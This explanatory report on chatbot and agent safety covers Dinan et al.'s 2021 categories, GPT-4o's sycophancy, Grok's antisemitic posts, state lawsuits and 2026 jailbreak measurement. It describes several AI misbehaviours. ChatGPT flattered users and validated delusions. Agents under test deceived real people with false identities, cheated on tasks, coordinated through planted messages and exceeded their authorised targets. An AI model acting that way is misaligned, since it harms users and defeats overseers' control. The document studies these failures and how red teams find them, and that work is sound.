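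That belief is closer to the impostor effect, in which a chatbot gives unsafe advice when somebody's health or life is at stake. In a 2018 study by Bickmore and others, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks would be all right that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then. The researchers judged that this could have been fatal. Siri had not given any advice, and the danger came from the participant's belief that it had understood the question.

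Dinan and colleagues argued that the ELIZA and impostor effects arise only in conversation. "I agree with you!" becomes harmful when it is a reply to a hateful message, so a developer cannot prevent the problem by deleting offensive text from the training data. They cited a 2018 experiment in which a chatbot trained on semi-automatically filtered data was less offensive but still responded badly to abuse. They thought better data and modelling might fix the Tay effect, but that to avoid the other two, a chatbot would have to recognise a dangerous situation and perhaps consult a human expert.

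One experiment with a simple model is weak evidence, but later results support the same conclusion. BlenderBot tended to agree with toxic users, and the filtered models of 2025 were no harder to provoke. The argument applies only to removing bad examples. Adding good ones can help, as the refusal dialogues in *Safety Pretraining* did.

Dinan and colleagues also blamed the way developers judged their chatbots. Developers usually measured how human or engaging a conversation seemed, without directly taking safety into account. The researchers imagined a companion chatbot that always told people what they most wanted to hear, even if this fed an unhealthy addiction. They asked whether such a system would need to be regulated like a drug or whether users should decide for themselves, but did not give an answer.

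### Tests for two of the three

The researchers published two kinds of checks, which they named with terms from software engineering. Unit tests run automatically on any chatbot that a program can send messages to, while integration tests need people to judge the replies.

The unit test for the Tay effect sends a chatbot 180 inputs in each of four settings: friendly chat, ordinary tweets, offensive messages and hostile conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. A list of rude words, the 2019 safety classifier and, optionally, Perspective then check the replies. At least one tool flagged 2.8% of BlenderBot's replies in friendly chat and 28.3% of its replies to offensive messages. But on 500 labelled messages, the word list caught only 7% of the unsafe ones, Perspective 35% and the classifier 49%.

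The unit test for the ELIZA effect gives a chatbot 510 prejudiced statements, such as "Women are foolish", and tries to detect agreement in three ways. The first counts a reply as agreement if its tone is positive, the second if it contains no negation, and the third if a Facebook classifier that takes the conversation as input labels it offensive.

| Chatbot | Positive tone | No negation | Offensive in context |
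|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (2.7 billion parameters) | 63% | 6% | 25% |
| DialoGPT | 76% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 15% | 89% |
| Kuki, a mostly rule-based chatbot | 61% | 87% | 75% |

More than half of DialoGPT's replies began "I don't know why you're being downvoted", a phrase from Reddit, and went on to agree. The second method counted these replies as disagreement because they contained the word "don't". Small changes in the user's wording could also change a chatbot's reply. BlenderBot answered "Women are usually foolish" with "I know, right?" but disagreed when the user wrote "I think women are foolish".

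Three of the researchers labelled 75 replies by hand and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.765, much higher than people usually reach when labelling offensiveness. Yet all three decided that whether a chatbot agrees with an insult was a poor thing to measure. A reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't agree with the insult but still isn't a good answer.

There was no test for the impostor effect. Dinan and colleagues knew of no open-source tool that could detect a request for medical advice, an intention to self-harm or an emergency in a chatbot conversation. They asked other researchers to build tests for these situations and suggested that chatbots respond with expert-written text, such as the number for emergency services.

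The integration tests reused the fixed conversations and human raters from Facebook's 2020 study. The raters could catch the ELIZA effect because they saw what the chatbot was replying to. But they judged only one reply at a time, so they could not see how a chatbot affected someone over weeks of conversation.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger and dizziness,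 which ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said its mistake was giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

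OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change could tip the balance. Let the total reward be

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. This can happen even if no user wants a dishonest assistant, as long as people are slightly more likely to press thumbs-up when the model agrees with them.

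### What the testers felt and the tests missed

Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

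OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but the checks did not include that work either. The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, which partly covered the impostor effect, but it did not test whether the model agreed too readily with well-meaning users. Gaps like this are behind the complaint that nobody knows how to red team for normal users.

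The A/B tests were also a poor safeguard, because their measures included user ratings and OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the model. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the tests. Xu and colleagues had avoided this kind of circularity when grading chatbots in 2020.

In 2021, Dinan and colleagues thought that chatbots agreed with harmful statements largely because they did not understand them, and recommended better language understanding. That explanation was reasonable for BlenderBot, which changed its opinion of women when a user added "I think". It does not explain GPT-4o, which understood language far better and agreed because its training rewarded agreement. Their criticism of measuring engagement has held up better.

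OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. It admitted that it had not given enough attention to how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

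### Long conversations and users in distress

Microsoft had already discovered that a chatbot could pass short tests and still go wrong in longer conversations. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. During a two-hour conversation, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or draw it into a tone the company had not intended. The company limited each session to five exchanges, then relaxed the limit.

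Such a cap works for a search engine but not for a product people use as a confidant. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer. Facebook's crowdworkers had also found unsafe replies easier to get later in a conversation, although they were deliberately trying to provoke them.

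In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI had clinicians help define good responses, and tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to its automatic graders, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so disagreement among raters, a problem in earlier work, remained even when the raters were experts.

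OpenAI chose hard cases for this test, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. But even a 1% failure rate would affect about 12,000 people a week if each had one such conversation.

The company also added parental controls in September 2025 and later added a tool that predicts a user's age. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of these protections did not work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

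### What the states allege

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. No court has yet found the allegations true, and many of them come from press reports and private lawsuits.

Several of them fit the 2021 categories closely. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told a Texas teenager, Sam Nelson, that he could safely combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax, and that he died after following the advice. This closely resembles the OxyContin example, except that ChatGPT allegedly answered the question. Florida also cites a study in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency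 care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. BlenderBot was just as sensitive to wording in 2021, but on a question with lower stakes.

Florida cites the case of Allan Brooks as an example of harmful agreement. Brooks, who had not completed high school, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he asked whether it was real, ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversation and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Many of those messages might have seemed merely encouraging in a test that scored one reply at a time.

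Florida's most serious allegations are that ChatGPT helped a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, plan his suicide when it should have tried to stop him, and that it answered questions about weapons and crowds from a student who then killed two people at Florida State University.

Florida's evidence of sycophancy is uneven. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because "yes" is often the right answer. Adler's figures are more informative because Brooks was wrong, but they come from one extreme case. Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so people would keep talking and buy subscriptions. OpenAI describes the flattery of April 2025 as an unintended result of training.

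In its reply to Florida, quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI listed its age prediction, its parental tools and a more protective version for minors and people whose age it is unsure of. It added that "pointing to this work will not bring a child back".

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan attacks. They want the courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on self-improving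 models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the suits may predate ChatGPT for Teens. That could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, though it would not excuse earlier failures.

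California's suit of November 2026 is different. It mainly concerns AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's research environment and attacked another company.

### Grok and the retired instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions in public on X, which was called Twitter when Tay ran there. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening and published an explanation a few days later, much of which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

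According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Grok received them along with the posts it was answering. xAI's engineers tested the instructions and identified three that mattered. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer like a human and "keep it engaging".

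According to xAI, these instructions had two main effects. Grok sometimes set aside its values to give an engaging answer, and it followed the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Online for about 16 hours | Faulty update live for 16 hours |
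| Best-documented cause | A "repeat after me" command | Instructions to match the tone of a thread and be engaging |
| Users' part | Dictated most of the worst tweets | Wrote posts that Grok echoed or built on |
| Offensive remarks nobody asked for | Yes | Yes, in some cases |
| Learning from users | Doubtful | No part in xAI's explanation |
| Company's explanation | A coordinated attack on an unnamed vulnerability | Three instructions, which it quoted |
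| Aftermath | Permanent withdrawal, apart from an accidental return | Back on X after xAI removed the instructions |

With both Tay and Grok, a small piece of text or code around the language system let users' hatred through. But Tay mostly repeated users' words, whereas Grok wrote its own, so deleting a single repeat command could not have fixed Grok. xAI was also much more open than Microsoft about what had gone wrong, and it published Grok's new instructions so that outsiders could examine them.

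xAI's statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), understates the model's role by calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". xAI had not changed the model that night, but Grok was instructed to be engaging and match a thread's tone, not to praise Hitler, and a model with firmer safety training might have refused to go that far. xAI's account also explains the echoing better than the offensive replies that nobody had prompted.

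Grok's failure was a Tay effect in that the chatbot posted hate speech, but its mechanism was closer to the ELIZA effect, because much of the trouble came from Grok going along with other people. The 2021 categories overlap here, so a developer who used them only to label bad outputs might look for the wrong cause.

The 2021 tests could probably have caught the fault if xAI had run something like them on the complete system, as software engineers do in an integration test to check that a product's parts work together. If 5% of Grok's replies to hateful threads were offensive, 180 test conversations would be almost certain to produce at least one. Even at 1%, the chance would be 84%. But a test of the model without the restored instructions would have found nothing unusual.

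Checking the chatbot's output would have been another defence. In its first response, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This suggests that it previously had no effective filter, five years after Facebook had shown how much a safety layer could help. xAI had also had a warning in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

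### Forgotten or outweighed

OpenAI knew about the risk of flattery before April 2025. By its own account, its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, discouraged it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, and it gave good scores more weight than the unease of some testers. Neither of its posts cites the 2021 paper, so it may have learned of the risk elsewhere, and the paper's warning may have been forgotten.

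It is harder to say what OpenAI weighed the risk against. OpenAI says it trusted its users' approval, while the states say it wanted profit. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because people who enjoy a chatbot also tend to use it more.

Internal records could show which explanation is right. If nobody had ever proposed a sycophancy test for releases, the fault was probably a gap between OpenAI's researchers and the people who approved its products. If somebody had proposed one and managers had rejected it to save time or protect usage figures, they had knowingly put those goals first. Such records may become public. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that in June a coalition of 42 states demanded documents about sycophancy and about how OpenAI keeps users engaged.

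In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into one week to release GPT-4o ahead of competitors. If true, this would show that OpenAI put speed before safety when it first released the model in 2024, but not that it did so again with the April 2025 update, for which OpenAI has described no such deadline.

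In December 2025 a group of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about sycophantic replies, so any large developer would now find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem. The Iowa Attorney General published the letter.

The most useful evidence about xAI would be the history of the three instructions. The company called them deprecated, which means somebody had already decided to stop using them. If they were dropped because they made Grok hateful, xAI knew the danger and failed to keep the old text out of its product. If they were dropped for an unrelated reason, xAI may not have learned what they could do until 8 July. Records of any tests xAI ran on the update would show whether anyone had thought to check.

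## How frontier models are red teamed in 2026

Leading AI developers now describe much of their safety testing in system cards. Anthropic published one in November 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everybody because of its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

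### What Anthropic tests, and with whom

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card section by section. The harms it covers include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, political or commercial influence campaigns, and agents that obey instructions hidden in the material they read. A long section on alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended, covers cheating on tasks, dishonesty and escapes from test environments. Anthropic used both people and automated audits, and the outside evaluators METR and the UK's AI Security Institute also ran tests.

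In the biology trial, teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on hard research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. For work done with Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model overrated the originality of its ideas.

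A worker at Facebook in 2020 could judge a reply in a few seconds. Anthropic's trial took up to two working days per person and then required expert graders, but its main result is still an estimate of what people could have done without the model. A comparison group without the model would give better evidence of this than the participants' opinions.

Other tests are much shorter. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias, along with multi-turn tests that it updates as attackers change their behaviour.

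### What would delay a release

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher of its two biology thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed the decision. This is a serious weakness because, if a developer doesn't name the number in advance, each new model can do slightly better than the last without any of them seeming to cross a line.

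Crossing a risk threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, the first model with a Critical rating, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first.

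Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government banned it for non-citizens because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases.

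Testers are more useful if they find faults before a model launches, but some have little time to do so. A few told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and that larger tests were becoming too expensive to run (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

### Three pages on challenging prompts

Offensive speech was the main subject of chatbot safety in 2020, but it now takes up very little of a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no heading for it in the table of contents. It probably comes under "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", which runs to about three pages and presumably covers other forbidden content too. The sections on alignment and on monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour) total 51 pages.

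Page counts are a crude measure, because developers can report the results of an established test in a small table, while a new kind of test needs explaining. But the protection itself also seems uneven. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. The second category is broad, so the ten-minute figure may not apply to hate speech.

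Some other chatbot harms have regained attention. The GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections on users under 18, health advice, and conversations about mental health in which simulated users pressure the model. This is an advance on 2021, when Dinan and colleagues found no tool for testing whether a chatbot handled a medical emergency safely. There are also public tests for sycophancy.

### Gray Swan and the single attempt

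Each developer chooses what goes into its card, and the tests differ between companies. Outside organisations can give several companies' models the same test. Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, had published reports on 78 models by December 2026.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores how well a model's safeguards hold when someone uses jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so 1.4% means about one success in 70 attempts.

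| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The company gets its attacks from public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024, in which people had 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

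A crowd of this size can find attacks that a company's own staff would miss. Gray Swan's researchers then build benchmarks to test new models, and keep the items private so that developers cannot train on them. But an attack devised against one model may poorly predict what the same person could do to the next. Facebook's 180 hostile dialogues had this limitation in 2020, because workers had written them while attacking other bots.

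Gray Swan also sells security products to companies whose models it ranks. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers when the company raised $40 million in May. Gray Swan's page *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists nine Claude system cards that its research informed. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy. But a customer may have learned from similar attacks before the test, which would make its model look safer than it is against other kinds of attack.

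### FAR.AI and the price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software that recombined them. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models, asking for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

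The published figure is the estimated cost of finding one such attack with this software. In a simplified version,

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{\text{cost of testing one candidate}}{\text{share of candidates that are universal}}$$

Suppose testing a candidate costs $2. On average, an attacker will spend $60 to find a universal one if one candidate in 30 is universal, and $14,000 if only one in 7,000 is.

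FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results, with invented numbers no longer needed:

| Model | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

This measure is more relevant to serious misuse because it requires an attack to be reliable. Somebody with a ten-step project needs ten useful answers. Getting them takes an average of 1,000 attempts if each has a 1% chance of success, but only about 13 with an attack that works three quarters of the time. The attacker has to find that attack only once and can then share it.

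The dollar figures apply to an unskilled attacker who uses this software. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It also withheld some attacks, so the two models that survived were not tested against every attack its researchers knew. Specialists have had more success. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in every system it had tested, although the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40.

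The wide range of prices matters because an attacker can choose the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards do little to stop someone who can get similar help from Grok for $58, but they still matter for anything that only the more capable models can do.

### Scale's two scores

A model should usually refuse a request for a nerve agent, but how it should answer a security question depends on the user's purpose. A company may scan its own network to find and fix weak points, and an attacker may run the same scan to break in. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale deals with this problem.

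Scale's graders score the request before they see the response. Otherwise, the request would look innocent or malicious depending on whether the answer was harmless or dangerous. The graders then score how much closer the response brought the user to doing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the program and may only have to choose a target.

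The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working scanning tool is a medium-level finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders ignore cover stories and score the conversation as a whole, so three answers that look harmless separately are scored as a weapon if they combine into one. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure. Llama Guard had already judged users and assistants separately in 2023, but Scale uses its judgement of the user to decide how strictly to judge the assistant.

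In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. The worst, an open-weight model, produced a violation on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These rates come from only part of the full method. Each prompt was a single message, and another language model counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to use. The rates therefore measure how often a model gave usable help, but not how many failures were critical or how many defenders the models turned away.

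Scale does this work for AI developers, companies and governments, so its article is also an advertisement. Its advice to score the request first is still sensible, and other testers could easily adopt it.

### Comparing the measures with 2020

| Measure | What the number means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Share of replies to 180 fixed hostile dialogues that people found acceptable | New attacks on the finished bot |
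| Gray Swan | Chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards | How many attempts an attacker makes |
| FAR.AI | Cost of finding an attack that works on most requests in a subject | Occasional successes, and attacks that the software cannot build |
| Scale | Share of single prompts that draw usable help with a cyberattack | Persistence over several messages |

The similar results for BlenderBot and Gemini 4 Neon can't be meaningfully compared, because they measure different things. Facebook's raters judged whether remarks were acceptable in a conversation, and with its best safety layer BlenderBot gave unacceptable replies in 5.6% of the hostile dialogues. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% score for chemical weapons is based on Gray Swan's count of breaks in the safeguards against them. The attackers of 2026 also had far more practice, and some were competing for money.

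All four measures depend on how someone defines failure, and evaluators often disagree about the same text. FAR.AI's price has an advantage here because a scorer that is slightly too strict or too lenient will shift the estimate but is unlikely to turn $58 into $14,000.

### A 1% chance, many times over

A score of 1% looks reassuring, and for a person who tries once it is. If the chance of success on each attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

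$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 2.9% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, which might take an afternoon by hand or a few minutes with a program. The bottom row matches GPT-6.2 Astra's score for biological weapons, and the top row matches the hardest model in Gray Swan's November competition.

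The formula assumes that attempts are independent, each with the same chance of success whatever happened before, but real attempts affect one another. A message that has failed once will probably fail if it is sent again. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better over time, and a developer who notices a hundred suspicious requests can close the account.

Gray Swan's own figures show how badly the assumption can fail. In one set of competition results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. If every message had had that chance, anyone who sent 100 would have been 94% likely to succeed at least once. People sent more than 1,200 on average, yet only 1,179 of them, or 26%, succeeded at all. Many probably gave up after a few messages, and skill must also have varied a great deal.

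Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of people can break a model with 11% of their messages and the rest never can. The average success rate is still about 2.8%. A randomly chosen person now has at most a one in four chance of succeeding, however many messages they send, but a skilled person has a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 messages. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from most users and understates the danger from the skilled ones.

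Even if attempts aren't independent, a developer should expect about 100 breaks when 1% of 10,000 attempts succeed on average, whether one expert causes all of them or 100 people cause one each.

### Why single-message tests took over, and why conversations came back

The attacks in Facebook's 2020 work were whole conversations, but many later benchmarks used one prompt and one response, largely for convenience. Researchers can send the same list of prompts to every model, have a classifier score the responses and repeat the test next year. A conversation is harder to standardise because each message a tester writes depends on the model's previous reply. Researchers can reuse a fixed conversation, but the earlier replies in it come from another model, not the one being tested.

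Capable language models made conversations easier to test, since a model can now play a persistent attacker. Developers also had more reason to test them, because the behaviour of both Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT sometimes became less safe in long conversations. Cisco describes conversations of several messages as "where attackers actually live", because real attackers rephrase a request after a refusal.

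In May 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, published results for 15 models that it had tested with both single messages and conversations. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The rate was more than 54 points higher in conversation for Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. A buyer who had seen only the single-message scores could have picked the wrong model. When Cisco switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, its rate in conversation fell by almost 45 points.

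Part of the rise in attack success during conversations may come from repetition. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, but ten independent tries at 2.74% would succeed at least once about 24% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that gradual persuasion worked. Repetition can't explain the Nova results, because extra tries alone would never make an attacker less successful. Spreading a request over several messages evidently helps attackers against some models and hurts them against others.

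OpenAI seems to be moving towards multi-turn testing. Its September card for GPT-6 Astra had both a "static" jailbreak test and a multi-turn one, while the contents of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, list only the multi-turn test. Gray Swan uses both kinds. Scale still uses single-message tests, with a set of 1,849 prompts, and they remain the practical choice for comparing many models quickly.

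### When the tested system can act

When an agent fails, the harm may come from what it does rather than what it writes. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing also acted against outsiders.

The institute asked agents to solve a very difficult cybersecurity problem. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block malicious behaviour. As Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Investigators traced 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public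 software project. The institute believed nobody had come to real harm.

Nobody had tried to provoke this behaviour. In chatbot red teaming, a person deliberately kept pushing the system until it misbehaved, whereas these agents had a legitimate task and were under pressure because it was almost impossible. The testers had not expressly forbidden the agents to use the open internet or deceive people, and their monitoring was not in real time.

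The institute could not tell when the agent understood that the people it tried to deceive were real. A model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may behave differently from one that knows it is hurting someone, so the incident is uncertain evidence of how these models would act in ordinary work.

Agents can also affect each other's tests. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing what it had left behind, and other agents found and used them. A chatbot test ends with the conversation, but this run changed the conditions for later ones, so the evaluators could not treat all 122 runs as independent trials.

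The institute concluded that evaluators should allow internet access only when a test needs it, watch the test live so that they can block an agent in time, and assume from the start that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. Anthropic's precautions in 2022 were meant to protect the workers who read disturbing replies. A test of an agent also needs precautions for people who don't know about it.

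The unit of measurement changes too. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Evaluators have to examine the agent's actions as well as its messages to find cheating. For cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent and having specialists judge whether what it built is dangerous.

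OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The process follows the older cycle of attacking a model and repairing the faults found, except that the fault was exposed by an accident rather than a paid attacker.

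The 0% needs some caution, partly because OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of trials. If there were 100, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Developers also know most about the failures they have already seen. For a broader check, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a large improvement but still far from zero. OpenAI now runs a monitor whenever Astra uses software tools for customers.
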